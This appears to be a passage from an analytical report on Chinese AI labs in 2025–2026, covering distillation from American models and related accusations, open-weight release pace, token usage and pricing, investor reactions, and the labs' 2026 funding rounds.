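Suppose a richer lab has ten times as much compute as a poorer one. A new method that makes compute three times as useful for both labs leaves the gap at ten to one, but if distillation makes only the poorer lab's compute three times as useful, the gap falls to about 3.3 to 1.

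At 2025 growth rates, a tenfold gap equals about ten months of frontier progress, and a 3.3-fold gap about five. The Chinese models probably lag by four to eight months, which corresponds to a 2.6-fold to 6.6-fold gap. All the Chinese labs' advantages together therefore need only have narrowed a tenfold gap by a factor of 1.5 to 4. A threefold gain from distillation falls within that range, so distillation could be the whole explanation, though the arithmetic doesn't prove it. MiniMax and Zhipu each had a larger gap to close, because the tenfold gap is between Anthropic and the two of them combined.

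### Inventing methods and copying them

Epoch AI doubts that poorer labs invent faster, because they can run fewer experiments and richer labs can outbid them for the best researchers. DeepSeek and Moonshot also publish most of what they invent.

Copying looks more promising, because something is often much easier to do once others have shown it is possible. Epoch AI's example from outside language models is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team that knew only the outline of its design built a rival within about seven months. The rival scored 80% on a test where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. Reasoning models spread even faster, and several labs besides DeepSeek had their own within months of OpenAI's o1.

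DeepSeek tested how much of R1's ability could come from reinforcement learning alone. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company took its V3 base model and trained it without worked examples, rewarding it only for correct final answers in the right format. The model's score on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1, which also learned from worked examples, scored only slightly higher, at 79.8%.

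V3 may still have learned something from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages in its training data contained many answers written by those models, though it says it did not include such text intentionally. It therefore repeated the experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model that Alibaba had released a month before o1. Reinforcement learning raised the model's AIME score to 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's finished version. Qwen2-Math-7B came out too early to have learned from o1's outputs, though it could have learned from those of older OpenAI models.

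OpenAI's o1 gave DeepSeek evidence that reinforcement learning was worth pursuing. DeepSeek's engineers first tried it on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which repeatedly failed to improve on AIME. They saw large gains only after moving to models with 32 billion parameters or more. A lab with few chips might well have given up after those failures if OpenAI had not already shown that the approach could work.

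Epoch AI concludes, however, that copying probably can't make up for a tenfold gap in compute. Richer labs copy too, and a lab that understood a rival's method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a new model, while the frontier kept advancing.

### How much distillation saves

Distillation originally meant training a small model, the student, to match the probabilities that a larger one, the teacher, gives to every possible next token. Companies that sell access to their models don't provide all those probabilities, so a lab that distils from a rival works with text instead:

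1. It sends the teacher a large number of prompts and collects the answers, ideally with the reasoning written out.
2. It removes answers that are wrong or badly written.
3. It trains the student to predict the remaining text, token by token.
4. It continues with reinforcement learning on the student's own attempts.

A lab can also use the teacher to clean its training data or to grade its student's answers.

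The best public measurement comes from DeepSeek, which used R1 as the teacher for several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. It trained them on 800,000 samples, about 4 billion tokens by Epoch AI's estimate, without reinforcement learning. The table compares their results with those of R1, GPT-4o, and a Qwen2.5 model that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning instead. MATH-500 has easier competition problems than AIME, and GPQA tests graduate-level science.

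| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only, 32 billion | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% |

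For the 32-billion-parameter model, learning from R1 worked much better than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Distillation also improved mathematics far more than science. The smallest distilled model easily beat GPT-4o on AIME but scored 16 points below it on GPQA, probably because science questions require more stored knowledge. Epoch AI estimates that distillation saved several times the pretraining compute on GPQA and more than a hundred times on MATH. A lab that wants broad abilities should expect a saving closer to the GPQA figure.

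None of the student models matched R1 either. DeepSeek's engineers conclude that going beyond the current limits "may still require" stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

Olmo 3, an American model with 32 billion parameters, gives a broader measure. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report that they trained it partly on other models' outputs and used about a sixth as many tokens as Alibaba did for Qwen 3 32B. Epoch AI treats the sixfold reduction as an upper bound on what distillation contributed, because the team also improved its data and methods. Epoch AI also describes Olmo 3 as outperforming the best open models of its size, whereas Ettinger and colleagues say only that it narrows the gap to them. It beat Qwen 3 on the 2025 AIME problems (78.1% against 70.9%) but trailed on GPQA (57.5% against 67.3%). If Alibaba also trained Qwen 3 on other models'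 outputs, the comparison could understate the effect of distillation.

The sixfold saving also leaves out the compute used to produce the teachers' text. Training Olmo 3 took about 1.4 million GPU-hours, and according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the team used millions more to generate synthetic data. When a Chinese lab distils from Claude, Claude generates the text on Anthropic's chips. Interconnects therefore calls distillation a shortcut to more compute, which makes it especially valuable to a lab that can't buy enough chips.

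Epoch AI guesses from this patchy evidence that distillation narrows the gap severalfold. Taboga considers it still unresolved how well distillation works and how much it costs.

### The accusations

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In a letter to two US senators dated 10 June, it accused Alibaba of running a larger campaign between 22 April and 5 June, using almost 25,000 accounts. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment (Freifeld, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, 2026).

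The token counts below assume 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, as Interconnects does.

| Lab | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5 to 4 billion |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130 to 325 billion |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | 290 to 720 billion |

Interconnects considers DeepSeek's use too small to have mattered for V4. That is probably right for a model of V4's size, although 4 billion tokens were enough to transform the small Qwen models. Interconnects says the amounts for Moonshot and MiniMax could "meaningfully improve" the later stages of training. Those tokens would also have been cheap. At $25 per million tokens, the price of Claude Opus 4.8's output, MiniMax's would have cost $3 million to $8 million, compared with its 2025 research budget of $253 million.

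Anthropic says it attributed each of the three campaigns in its February statement with high confidence, but it published only totals and descriptions, not the records behind them. It also competes with these labs and supports export controls. Still, its figures are more credible than its broader claim that the labs' advances depend "in significant part" on American models, because the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much a model improved.

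The accusation about Kimi K3 is weaker. In an April memo, Michael Kratsios of the White House accused entities based mainly in China of industrial-scale distillation. On 22 July he wrote that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3, but he published no evidence. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said the same day that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Huang Zhenxin, a Moonshot executive, had denied distillation on 20 July, Egypt Independent reports. In a statement available in English in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, China's commerce ministry said the accusations lacked evidence and amounted to a double standard, since many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

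The dates also make it unlikely that Fable 5 contributed much to K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, 37 days before Moonshot launched K3, and disabled it worldwide after the US government restricted it on 12 June. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and worked on Olmo 3, concludes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that Fable 5 probably had no effect as a teacher model for K3. Moonshot could still have used older Claude models.

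### What distillation can't replace

Lambert's main reply to the accusations is that distillation only starts the later stages of training. Much of the rest is reinforcement learning, which needs the model's own attempts at tasks, so text from Claude can't replace them. Generating those attempts uses most of the computing in reinforcement learning, so a lab that distils still needs a lot of chips. Lambert thinks distillation matters less than it used to because reinforcement learning now contributes more to a model's final performance.

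A researcher at the AI company Zyphra goes further in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), arguing that Chinese labs would not slow down much without American models. American labs pay experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning. He thinks Chinese labs could do the same but distil because it is cheaper, and he admits that Zyphra also prefers distillation for this reason.

But distillation's lower cost is a large part of the objection, as Liang Wenfeng's reported complaint about the price of expert-written data suggests. If a lab could not otherwise pay for the work that distillation replaces, it depends on distillation even though a substitute exists.

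The strongest case for dependence is in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. It presents distillation as a way for China to remain "an even faster follower", and argues that campaigns this large would be "a remarkable strategic error" if they weren't worthwhile. Their size is a good reason to think distillation helps, but a campaign costs only a few million dollars, so it would be worth running even if it helped only a little.

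CNAS also says nobody has measured the effect of distillation directly because that would mean training the same large model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Looking at which tests Chinese models do well on doesn't help much, because a model would get similar coding scores whether its lab distilled coding skills or just concentrated on coding.

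### Borrowing in the other direction

American labs use Chinese work too. Microsoft trained MAI-Thinking-1 with a recipe close to the one DeepSeek published for R1, according to Interconnects. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the early fine-tuning of its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. Labs in both countries also build on older public research, including the Transformer.

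This weakens the charge that the Chinese labs only take from others, but by Epoch AI's test, it also means their own inventions do less to narrow the gap. Chinese labs publish detailed methods, while the leading American labs publish less but show what is possible and sell access to stronger models.

### If American spending fell

A cut in American spending would not slow the Chinese labs immediately, because they would still have several months of American progress to catch up with and could keep learning from models already released. After that, they would have to develop more new methods themselves.

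A rough calculation shows how much this might matter. Suppose that better algorithms make compute 3.5 times as useful each year, and that a share s of this progress depends on the leaders' spending and disappears. If a Chinese lab's own compute grows by a factor g each year, its progress slows by

s × log 3.5 / (log g + log 3.5)

| Algorithmic progress lost | Lab's compute grows fivefold a year | Lab's compute doubles each year |
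|---|---|---|
| Half | 22% slower | 32% slower |
| All | 44% slower | 64% slower |

Assuming that Chinese labs would lose all algorithmic progress is too pessimistic, because they have developed important methods of their own and Google could keep paying for research from its profits. But a lab whose compute only doubles each year, roughly Zhipu's position in 2025, relies more on better algorithms, so losing them would hurt it more. The calculation also assumes that Chinese companies would keep buying compute at the same pace after their American rivals cut back.

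Distillation would gradually become less useful as student models caught up with their teachers, though students sometimes overtake their teachers. In Interconnects' view, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus partly because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to American models would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent labs more than large companies such as ByteDance, which have plenty of their own data.

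The Chinese labs would therefore probably slow down if American spending fell, but they would not stop. How much they would slow is uncertain, because they have never had to work without richer rivals to learn from.

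## Open releases: their pace, their purpose and how rivals responded

The Chinese labs also influence the richer American companies they learn from. They give away most of their models, and a strong free model can make those companies' investors doubt that expensive research will pay, or push the companies to move faster.

### More than one release a month

The table lists the main open-weight releases of five labs. Most of the dates come from Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* and *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), and from Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026). The last column gives later versions, which mostly reuse an earlier model's design and often its parameters.

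| Lab | New model | Weights released | Months since its last new model | Later versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 | December 2024 | – | R1 (20 January 2025), V3.2 (December 2025) |
| DeepSeek | V4 | 24 April 2026 | 16 | – |
| DeepSeek | V4.1-Flash | 10 September 2026 | 4.5 | an update (October 2026) |
| Moonshot | K2 | July 2025 | – | K2 Thinking (November 2025), K2.5 (27 January 2026), K2.6 (April 2026), a coding version (12 June 2026) |
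| Moonshot | K3 | 27 July 2026 | 12 | K3.1 Pro (4 November 2026) |
| Qwen | Qwen3 | April 2025 | – | – |
| Qwen | Qwen3.5 | 15 February 2026 | 9.5 | Qwen3.6 (April 2026) |
| Qwen | Qwen3.8-Max | 12 August 2026 | 6 | – |
| Zhipu | GLM-4.5 | 28 July 2025 | – | – |
| Zhipu | GLM-5 | 12 February 2026 | 6.5 | GLM-5.2 (17 June 2026), GLM-5.3 (August 2026) |
| MiniMax | M1 | June 2025 | – | – |
| MiniMax | M2 | 27 October 2025 | 4 | M2.5 (12 February 2026) |
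| MiniMax | M3 | 13 June 2026 | 7.5 | a successor of the same size (19 October 2026) |

Excluding V3, the labs made 25 releases in 22 months. Only 12 of these were new models, and the average gap between a lab's new models was about eight months. Zhipu also launched GLM-5.4 in November 2026, without announcing a licence.

Later versions of a model cost less to build because the lab can skip most of the main stage of training, but some are large improvements. In July 2026 DeepSeek replaced its preview of V4-Flash with a finished version, which it said far outscored the preview of the much larger V4-Pro on agentic work (Liu, 2026, *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements*). Three weeks later it launched a model that also handles images (Deutscher, 2026, *DeepSeek debuts multimodal language model competitive with Opus 4.8*).

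Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) provides a way to separate the number of releases from the speed of progress. For the day each model's weights came out, Raschka looked up how long before that a public closed model had first reached the same score on an index that Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. R1 was 130 days behind, K3 was 95 and K3.1 Pro was 64. Adding the fall in the lag to the time between two releases gives the amount of frontier progress that the Chinese models covered:

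R1 to K3: 553 + (130 − 95) = 588 days of frontier progress in 553 days

K3 to K3.1 Pro: 100 + (95 − 64) = 131 days of frontier progress in 100 days

The five labs made 17 other releases between R1 and K3, yet the best Chinese open-weight models improved only about 6% faster than the frontier over that time. K3.1 Pro, though only an update, improved on K3 at a much faster rate. But 100 days is a short period, and by 3 December K3.1 Pro's lag behind the frontier had grown back to 93 days.

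Frequent releases do shorten the average lag, because a model falls further behind every day until its successor appears:

average lag ≈ lag on release day + half the time between releases

A lab that is three months behind on each release day and releases every six months has an average lag of six months. If it released every three months, the average would fall to four and a half months, even if its research went no faster.

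Free models from outside China have come close to the frontier before. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the frontier when it came out in July 2024.

### Why labs with few chips publish their weights

Once a lab has published a model, other companies can buy the chips and electricity to run it. American hosting companies can also use Nvidia chips that Chinese labs can't legally import. Fireworks, an American host, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026, according to Cloutier and colleagues. That was twice the volume OpenAI handled for developers at the end of March. Moonshot, which had to pause new subscriptions after launching K3, could not have served demand on that scale itself.

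Open releases also let Chinese labs reach customers who would never send their data to a Chinese company. Taboga notes that Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with state intelligence wherever their servers are. But a bank can run an openly released model on its own machines without sending the developer any data.

Some governments have a similar worry about American companies. Zhipu announced GLM-5.2 days after US officials briefly cut off some foreign users from Anthropic's newest models. Zhipu said nobody should be able to withdraw frontier AI at any moment (Gordon, 2026, *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs*).

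Outside developers can also improve an open model. Luong counts more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and argues that wide use leads to improvements, which lead to wider use. The count is weak evidence of how much Alibaba gains, because many of these models are small adaptations to one task and their makers don't have to share their work with Alibaba.

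The exchange of methods between labs is better evidence. Raschka shows that Moonshot's K3.1 Pro uses DeepSeek's sparse attention in 24 of its layers, while a GLM model from August 2026 uses Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention in 34 of its 45 layers. Sharing methods helps Moonshot's competitors, but it still benefits a lab that can run few experiments, as long as the others keep publishing too.

Open releases can also build a lab's reputation. Liang Wenfeng said in his 2024 interview that open publication earned DeepSeek respect and helped it attract talent. A famous model can also attract investors. Within days of K3's launch, the press reported that Moonshot was seeking a stock market listing at a valuation of about $30 billion.

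The Chinese government encourages openness too. The House Homeland Security Committee and China Select Committee (2026) describe open-weight releases as a state strategy to make other countries dependent. They cite a State Council call for an open-source ecosystem with "international influence". Luong leaves open whether the approach is a preference or an adaptation to necessity.

Commercial reasons seem to matter a good deal, judging by which companies publish their models. ByteDance and Alibaba have usually kept their best models closed, while the start-ups, which have the fewest chips, publish theirs. Tencent is an exception, a rich company that published a 770-billion-parameter model in August 2026.

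### Wide use and little revenue

The most quoted figures on use come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch between models from many companies. Cheng (2026), in *China's cheap AI flood*, reports that Chinese models overtook American ones there in February 2026. In one week that July, they accounted for 57% of the tokens that American firms used on OpenRouter, according to Gordon. Taboga estimates the weekly totals:

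| Week beginning | All tokens (trillion) | Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (trillion) | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The American labs lost share while use of their models grew almost fortyfold. OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. Fireworks alone processes 58 trillion tokens in about a day and a half, and many large customers buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

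Nor do tokens measure revenue. A study that Taboga cites found that closed models on OpenRouter cost $1.86 per million tokens on average in mid-2025, and open ones $0.23. If those prices had still applied in July 2026, and every other token had cost the open price, the four American labs' closed models would have had this share of the spending:

13.19 × 1.86 / (13.19 × 1.86 + 44.81 × 0.23) ≈ 70%

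The two House committees spent seven months investigating how American companies use Chinese models. They looked closely at Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The committees found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and almost as good as the best.

Airbnb's customer-service assistant runs on a customised Qwen model and handles about 80,000 conversations a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Airbnb says its AI runs mainly on American models. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. The House committees present Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor as illustrations and say much of the use is hard to track, so it is unclear how typical the three companies are.

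Publishing weights also limits what the developer can charge. If a lab charges much more than it costs to run the model, a hosting company with the same weights can undercut it. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) gives DeepSeek's off-peak price as $0.60 per million output tokens, while Anthropic charges $50 for Fable 5. A price close to the running cost leaves little to pay for research, so an open-weight lab needs another source of money, such as a rich owner, the state or investors. Publishing weights therefore helps with a shortage of chips but can make a lab more dependent on outside money.

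Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* finds that Chinese developers are trying various ways to earn money from open models, but that it is unclear whether these will last. The House committees say leading developers are running heavy losses while supported by state funds and subsidised compute.

### Tighter terms in 2026

DeepSeek has kept the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and sell a model. Other labs have added conditions. According to Lambert, a company that sells access to K3 needs a separate agreement with Moonshot above a threshold of $20 million. This condition applies to the hosting companies that supply the chips and gives Moonshot a way to claim part of what they earn. MiniMax set its threshold for M3 at $20 million a year, and Alibaba set one of $50 million for Qwen3.8-Max.

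Courts have not tested most of these licences. Lambert adds that companies have largely ignored requirements to display a model's name.

Some of the richest developers have gone further in restricting their models. Tencent released its 770-billion-parameter model under the permissive Apache licence in August but used its own licence for a new version in November. Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max but kept those of Qwen4-Max closed three months later.

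The House committees call this the "monetization phase" of a plan to create dependence. But Meta set the same $20 million threshold for Muse Spark Open, so companies may set such terms because they need revenue. If more Chinese labs follow Alibaba, they will earn more per user but lose some of the free capacity and outside help that made up for their lack of chips.

### How investors reacted to R1 and K3

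Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, compared share prices around the releases of R1 and K3. The market reacted to R1 about a week after its release, so he measured the change from 24 to 27 January 2025, which was one trading day. For K3 he used 15 to 17 July 2026.

| Change in price | Around R1 | Around K3 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large US companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
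| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | not yet listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | not yet listed | −35.1% |

Taboga suggests that investors drew different lessons from R1 and K3. R1 was cheap to train and use, so it raised doubts about how many chips AI companies would need. K3 was a new competitor at roughly the usual price.

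Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for K3, half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, but K3 used about twice as many tokens as a typical model. Running the full Artificial Analysis index cost $2,437 with K3, 29% less than the $3,443 it cost with GPT-5.6 Sol. The same tests cost $712 with GLM-5.2. K3 was also slow, producing less than half as many tokens per second as GPT-5.6 Sol.

On this reading, K3 mainly threatened other companies that sell little besides models. Zhipu had the best open-weight model until K3 was released. Alibaba has its own lab too, but it can make money from other companies' models through its cloud.

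Taboga warns against treating any of these falls as the effect of a release. Both releases came during earnings season, and in July 2026 investors were also reassessing chip companies while the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. Other news may have deepened the falls or offset part of the releases' effect, so the true effect could be smaller or larger than the figures. The choice of dates is also somewhat arbitrary.

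The contrast between the episodes has two further problems. Zhipu and MiniMax weren't publicly traded in January 2025, so R1 might have hurt them just as much without a share price to show it. And by mid-July 2026 Zhipu's shares had risen more than 1,100%, according to Gordon, so almost any bad news could have caused a steep fall. The difference in Nvidia's losses is more informative because the company was listed both times, and that difference fits Taboga's explanation but can't confirm it.

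### What American companies did

A few days after K3 appeared, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook it on the Artificial Analysis index. Google also released new models, including the fast Gemini 3.6 Flash. Some commentators suspect that American labs hold back finished models to release when a rival does, but Taboga finds no public evidence of this. Training a model takes far longer than a few days, so K3 could at most have changed the release date of Opus 5.

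American companies also gave existing customers more for their money. Cloutier and colleagues report that companies competing for users were offering "usage resets", which restore a subscriber's used-up allowance early. A reset works like a temporary discount but leaves list prices unchanged.

More American companies now publish open-weight models. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, and Google and Nvidia have continued to publish theirs. Meta released its last Llama models in April 2025, then returned to open weights in August 2026 with a model of about 30 billion parameters, followed by one of 816 billion in October. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December, though Raschka puts it almost six months behind the frontier.

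*Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) describes the autumn's releases as Western open models striking back. Some of the companies that released them had reasons to publish besides Chinese competition. Nvidia, for example, sells more chips when more people run models. But Chinese competition probably led to some training runs that would not otherwise have happened.

The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The House committees also recommend building an American alternative. Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) reports that the committees compare the spread of Chinese models to that of equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, and warn that removing the models later would take years and cost taxpayers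 billions.

So far Washington has mostly avoided bans. The Department of Homeland Security has restricted DeepSeek's role in federal civilian procurement, but Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that Washington debated a broader ban and decided against it. Many American technology companies, including most of the AI labs, had signed an open letter that July about the drawbacks of such restrictions.

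### Restraint or added pressure

In theory, cheap rivals could have either effect. Suppose that an American lab spends $1 billion training a model and can charge extra for it only until an equally good open model appears. To recover the cost it needs

extra revenue per month = training cost / months until the open model appears

Spread over eight months, $1 billion is $125 million a month, and over four months it is $250 million. A lab in this position could spend less on its next model or try to release it sooner.

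This simple calculation probably overstates the threat, because many customers stay with a supplier even when a cheaper model is as good. They have built their work around its tools, and they want support and someone to hold responsible when things go wrong. But some do leave when the savings are large. Taboga mentions the start-up Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

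R1 does not appear to have restrained spending. Nvidia's revenue was $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 and $82 billion in the same period a year later. Luong cites a forecast that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google would spend just over $400 billion on capital investment in 2026, but later estimates put the figure at $725 billion, about twice what the companies spent in 2025.

Taboga explains this by the Jevons paradox, in which making something cheaper to use increases total spending on it. Token use on OpenRouter, for example, grew 109-fold between January 2025 and July 2026, so total spending there grew unless the average price fell by more than 99%. But demand could have grown for other reasons, such as better models from American labs, so these figures don't prove that R1 caused the extra spending.

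Cheap Chinese models have probably added a little to the pressure on American companies. The effect is clearest in open-weight models and government policy. It is hard to detect in how quickly the largest American models are released, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already competing with each other.

The Chinese labs seem to put more pressure on one another. Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max within days of K3's launch and promised to publish its weights. Scarce capital did not stop these labs from racing, and it may have made losing a lead more dangerous for labs with no other business.

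A release like R1 could affect American spending differently in a weaker market. If a model as cheap and as close to the frontier appeared when OpenAI's investors were already nervous, it could give them a reason to withdraw.

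## What changed when investors' money arrived in 2026

The leading Chinese start-ups stopped being short of money in 2026. Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek raised about $38 billion between January and October, three times all the private investment in Chinese AI the year before. That is still little by American standards, since Anthropic alone had raised $141 billion by the autumn, but the change is large enough to compare the labs before and after. If investors' money speeds up the race, these labs should have released models sooner, or closer to the frontier, after raising it.

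### Rounds, listings and valuations

The table converts Hong Kong dollars at 7.84 and yuan at 6.72 to the US dollar. Zhipu's values are the price of the new shares multiplied by the total number of shares.

| Date | Lab | Raised (US$ billion) | Value of the company (US$ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Moonshot | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| January 2026 | Zhipu (Hong Kong listing) | 0.55 | about 7 |
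| May | Moonshot | over 2 | 20 |
| June | DeepSeek | 7.4 | 50 to 59 |
| July | Zhipu (new shares) | 4.0 | 94 |
| July | Moonshot | 3.5 | 35 |
| September | Zhipu (new shares and bonds) | 5.0 | 44 |
| October | DeepSeek | about 15.7 | about 92 |

Zhipu listed on 8 January at HK$116.20 a share, according to 财经网's *智谱科创板IPO辅导状态变更为“辅导验收”，拟募资150亿元* (2026), and MiniMax listed a day later. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, puts Zhipu's market value on 17 June at $95 billion and MiniMax's at $17.7 billion. Zhipu's shares peaked on 26 June at HK$2,980, valuing the company at about $170 billion. Cao (2026) reports in *Shares soar as Zhipu AI and Iluvatar CoreX launch secondary placements* that Zhipu sold 19.8 million new shares in July at 13% below the market price. By early September its value had dropped to $66 billion, according to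 China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026).

Moonshot stayed private. On 31 December 2025 its chief executive, Yang Zhilin, told staff that the company held more than 10 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion) in cash. He was in no hurry to list because he expected to raise more from private investors. Moonshot sought $1 billion to $2 billion in its summer round and raised $3.5 billion, at eight times December's valuation, according to 腾讯财经's *超额融资35亿美元，月之暗面逼近500亿估值*. Kitson (2026), in *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO*, reported in October that a subsequent round had valued Moonshot at around $50 billion and that the company aimed to list in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2027.

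DeepSeek raised the most. It first sought 50 billion yuan for its second round, then about 100 billion because demand was strong, and finally took about 105.5 billion, according to earlier reports cited in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* gives almost the same figure. DeepSeek has not disclosed the amount, but company records show that the new investors' partnership holds 17.3% of the lab, which fits the reported sum and valuation. The two rounds total about $23 billion, more than 30 times the $700 million in fees that High-Flyer may have earned in 2025.

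DeepSeek has also hired CITIC Securities for a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, which it hopes to complete in 2027, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026). Zhipu and MiniMax plan second listings in Shanghai, where Zhipu wants to raise another 15 billion yuan.

### How much of the money was speculative

Zhipu's share sales fit the definition of speculative capital best. At $95 billion, the company was worth more than 900 times its 2025 revenue, so investors were clearly paying for expected growth. The bonds it sold in September combine a loan with a bet on its share price. They pay no interest, but holders can exchange them for shares at HK$892.50 each, so holders gain mainly if the share price rises above that level. If it doesn't, Zhipu owes them their money back.

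Moonshot's July round also fits. By June the company had annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions and contracts, of $300 million, according to *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026), so investors valued the company at about 117 times that revenue. Some of Moonshot's backers had other motives. Alibaba rents it chips, and the state-owned operator China Mobile and Meituan's investment arm joined the May round.

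DeepSeek's June round is the least speculative of the large rounds. The amounts below come from 陈 (2026), *DeepSeek完成500亿元创纪录融资，交易架构设计特殊*, and the shares are based on an assumed total of 50 billion yuan.

| Source of the June money | Billion yuan | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder | 20 | 40% |
| Tencent, the battery maker CATL, JD.com and NetEase | 21 | 42% |
| The venture capital firm IDG Capital | 3 | 6% |
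| National AI fund | 1 | 2% |
| Others | about 5 | about 10% |

Liang's money presumably came mostly from High-Flyer, and the four companies could pay out of their earnings from other businesses. The companies may also want more than a higher valuation. Tencent, for example, can use DeepSeek's models in its own products, and CATL could sell batteries to DeepSeek's data centres. Only IDG's 6% is clearly speculative, though some of the unnamed investors' money may be too.

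The terms were also unusual. Outside investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, they got no votes, and they agreed not to sell for five years. Liang's team also asked each investment fund who its backers were. The national AI fund was the exception, with voting rights and no lock-up.

The lock-up was meant to keep out people who wanted a quick profit, and it mainly frees Liang from investors who want early sales or a quick listing. The remaining money can still be speculative, because an investor who has to wait until 2031 may be betting on a much higher valuation. Even without the lock-up, DeepSeek would normally keep the cash it had raised, since a shareholder who sells is usually paid by the buyer. In a crash, DeepSeek could carry on with that cash but might still struggle to raise more.

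The October round is harder to classify. Its five largest contributors supplied about 42% of the money: Tencent and CATL-backed funds (9.6% each), China Mobile and an entity under CITIC Securities (about 7.7% each), and the investment firm Monolith (7.2%). Monolith is the most obvious speculator. CITIC may have been one too, and it had an extra reason to want a high valuation because it was preparing DeepSeek's listing.

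The rest came from many technology companies, manufacturers and investment firms, including the phone maker Vivo and the carmaker Geely. They valued DeepSeek at about 510 billion yuan before the new money, at least a quarter more than investors had in June. Yet DeepSeek's managers had told investors they would put open models and research on human-level AI ahead of short-term sales, as 金融界's *曝DeepSeek拟今年启动IPO！* (2026) reports. A purely financial investor who accepted this was relying almost entirely on a higher future valuation. The October round was therefore probably more speculative than the June one, but a large part of it was strategic or state money.

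### The autumn fall in share prices

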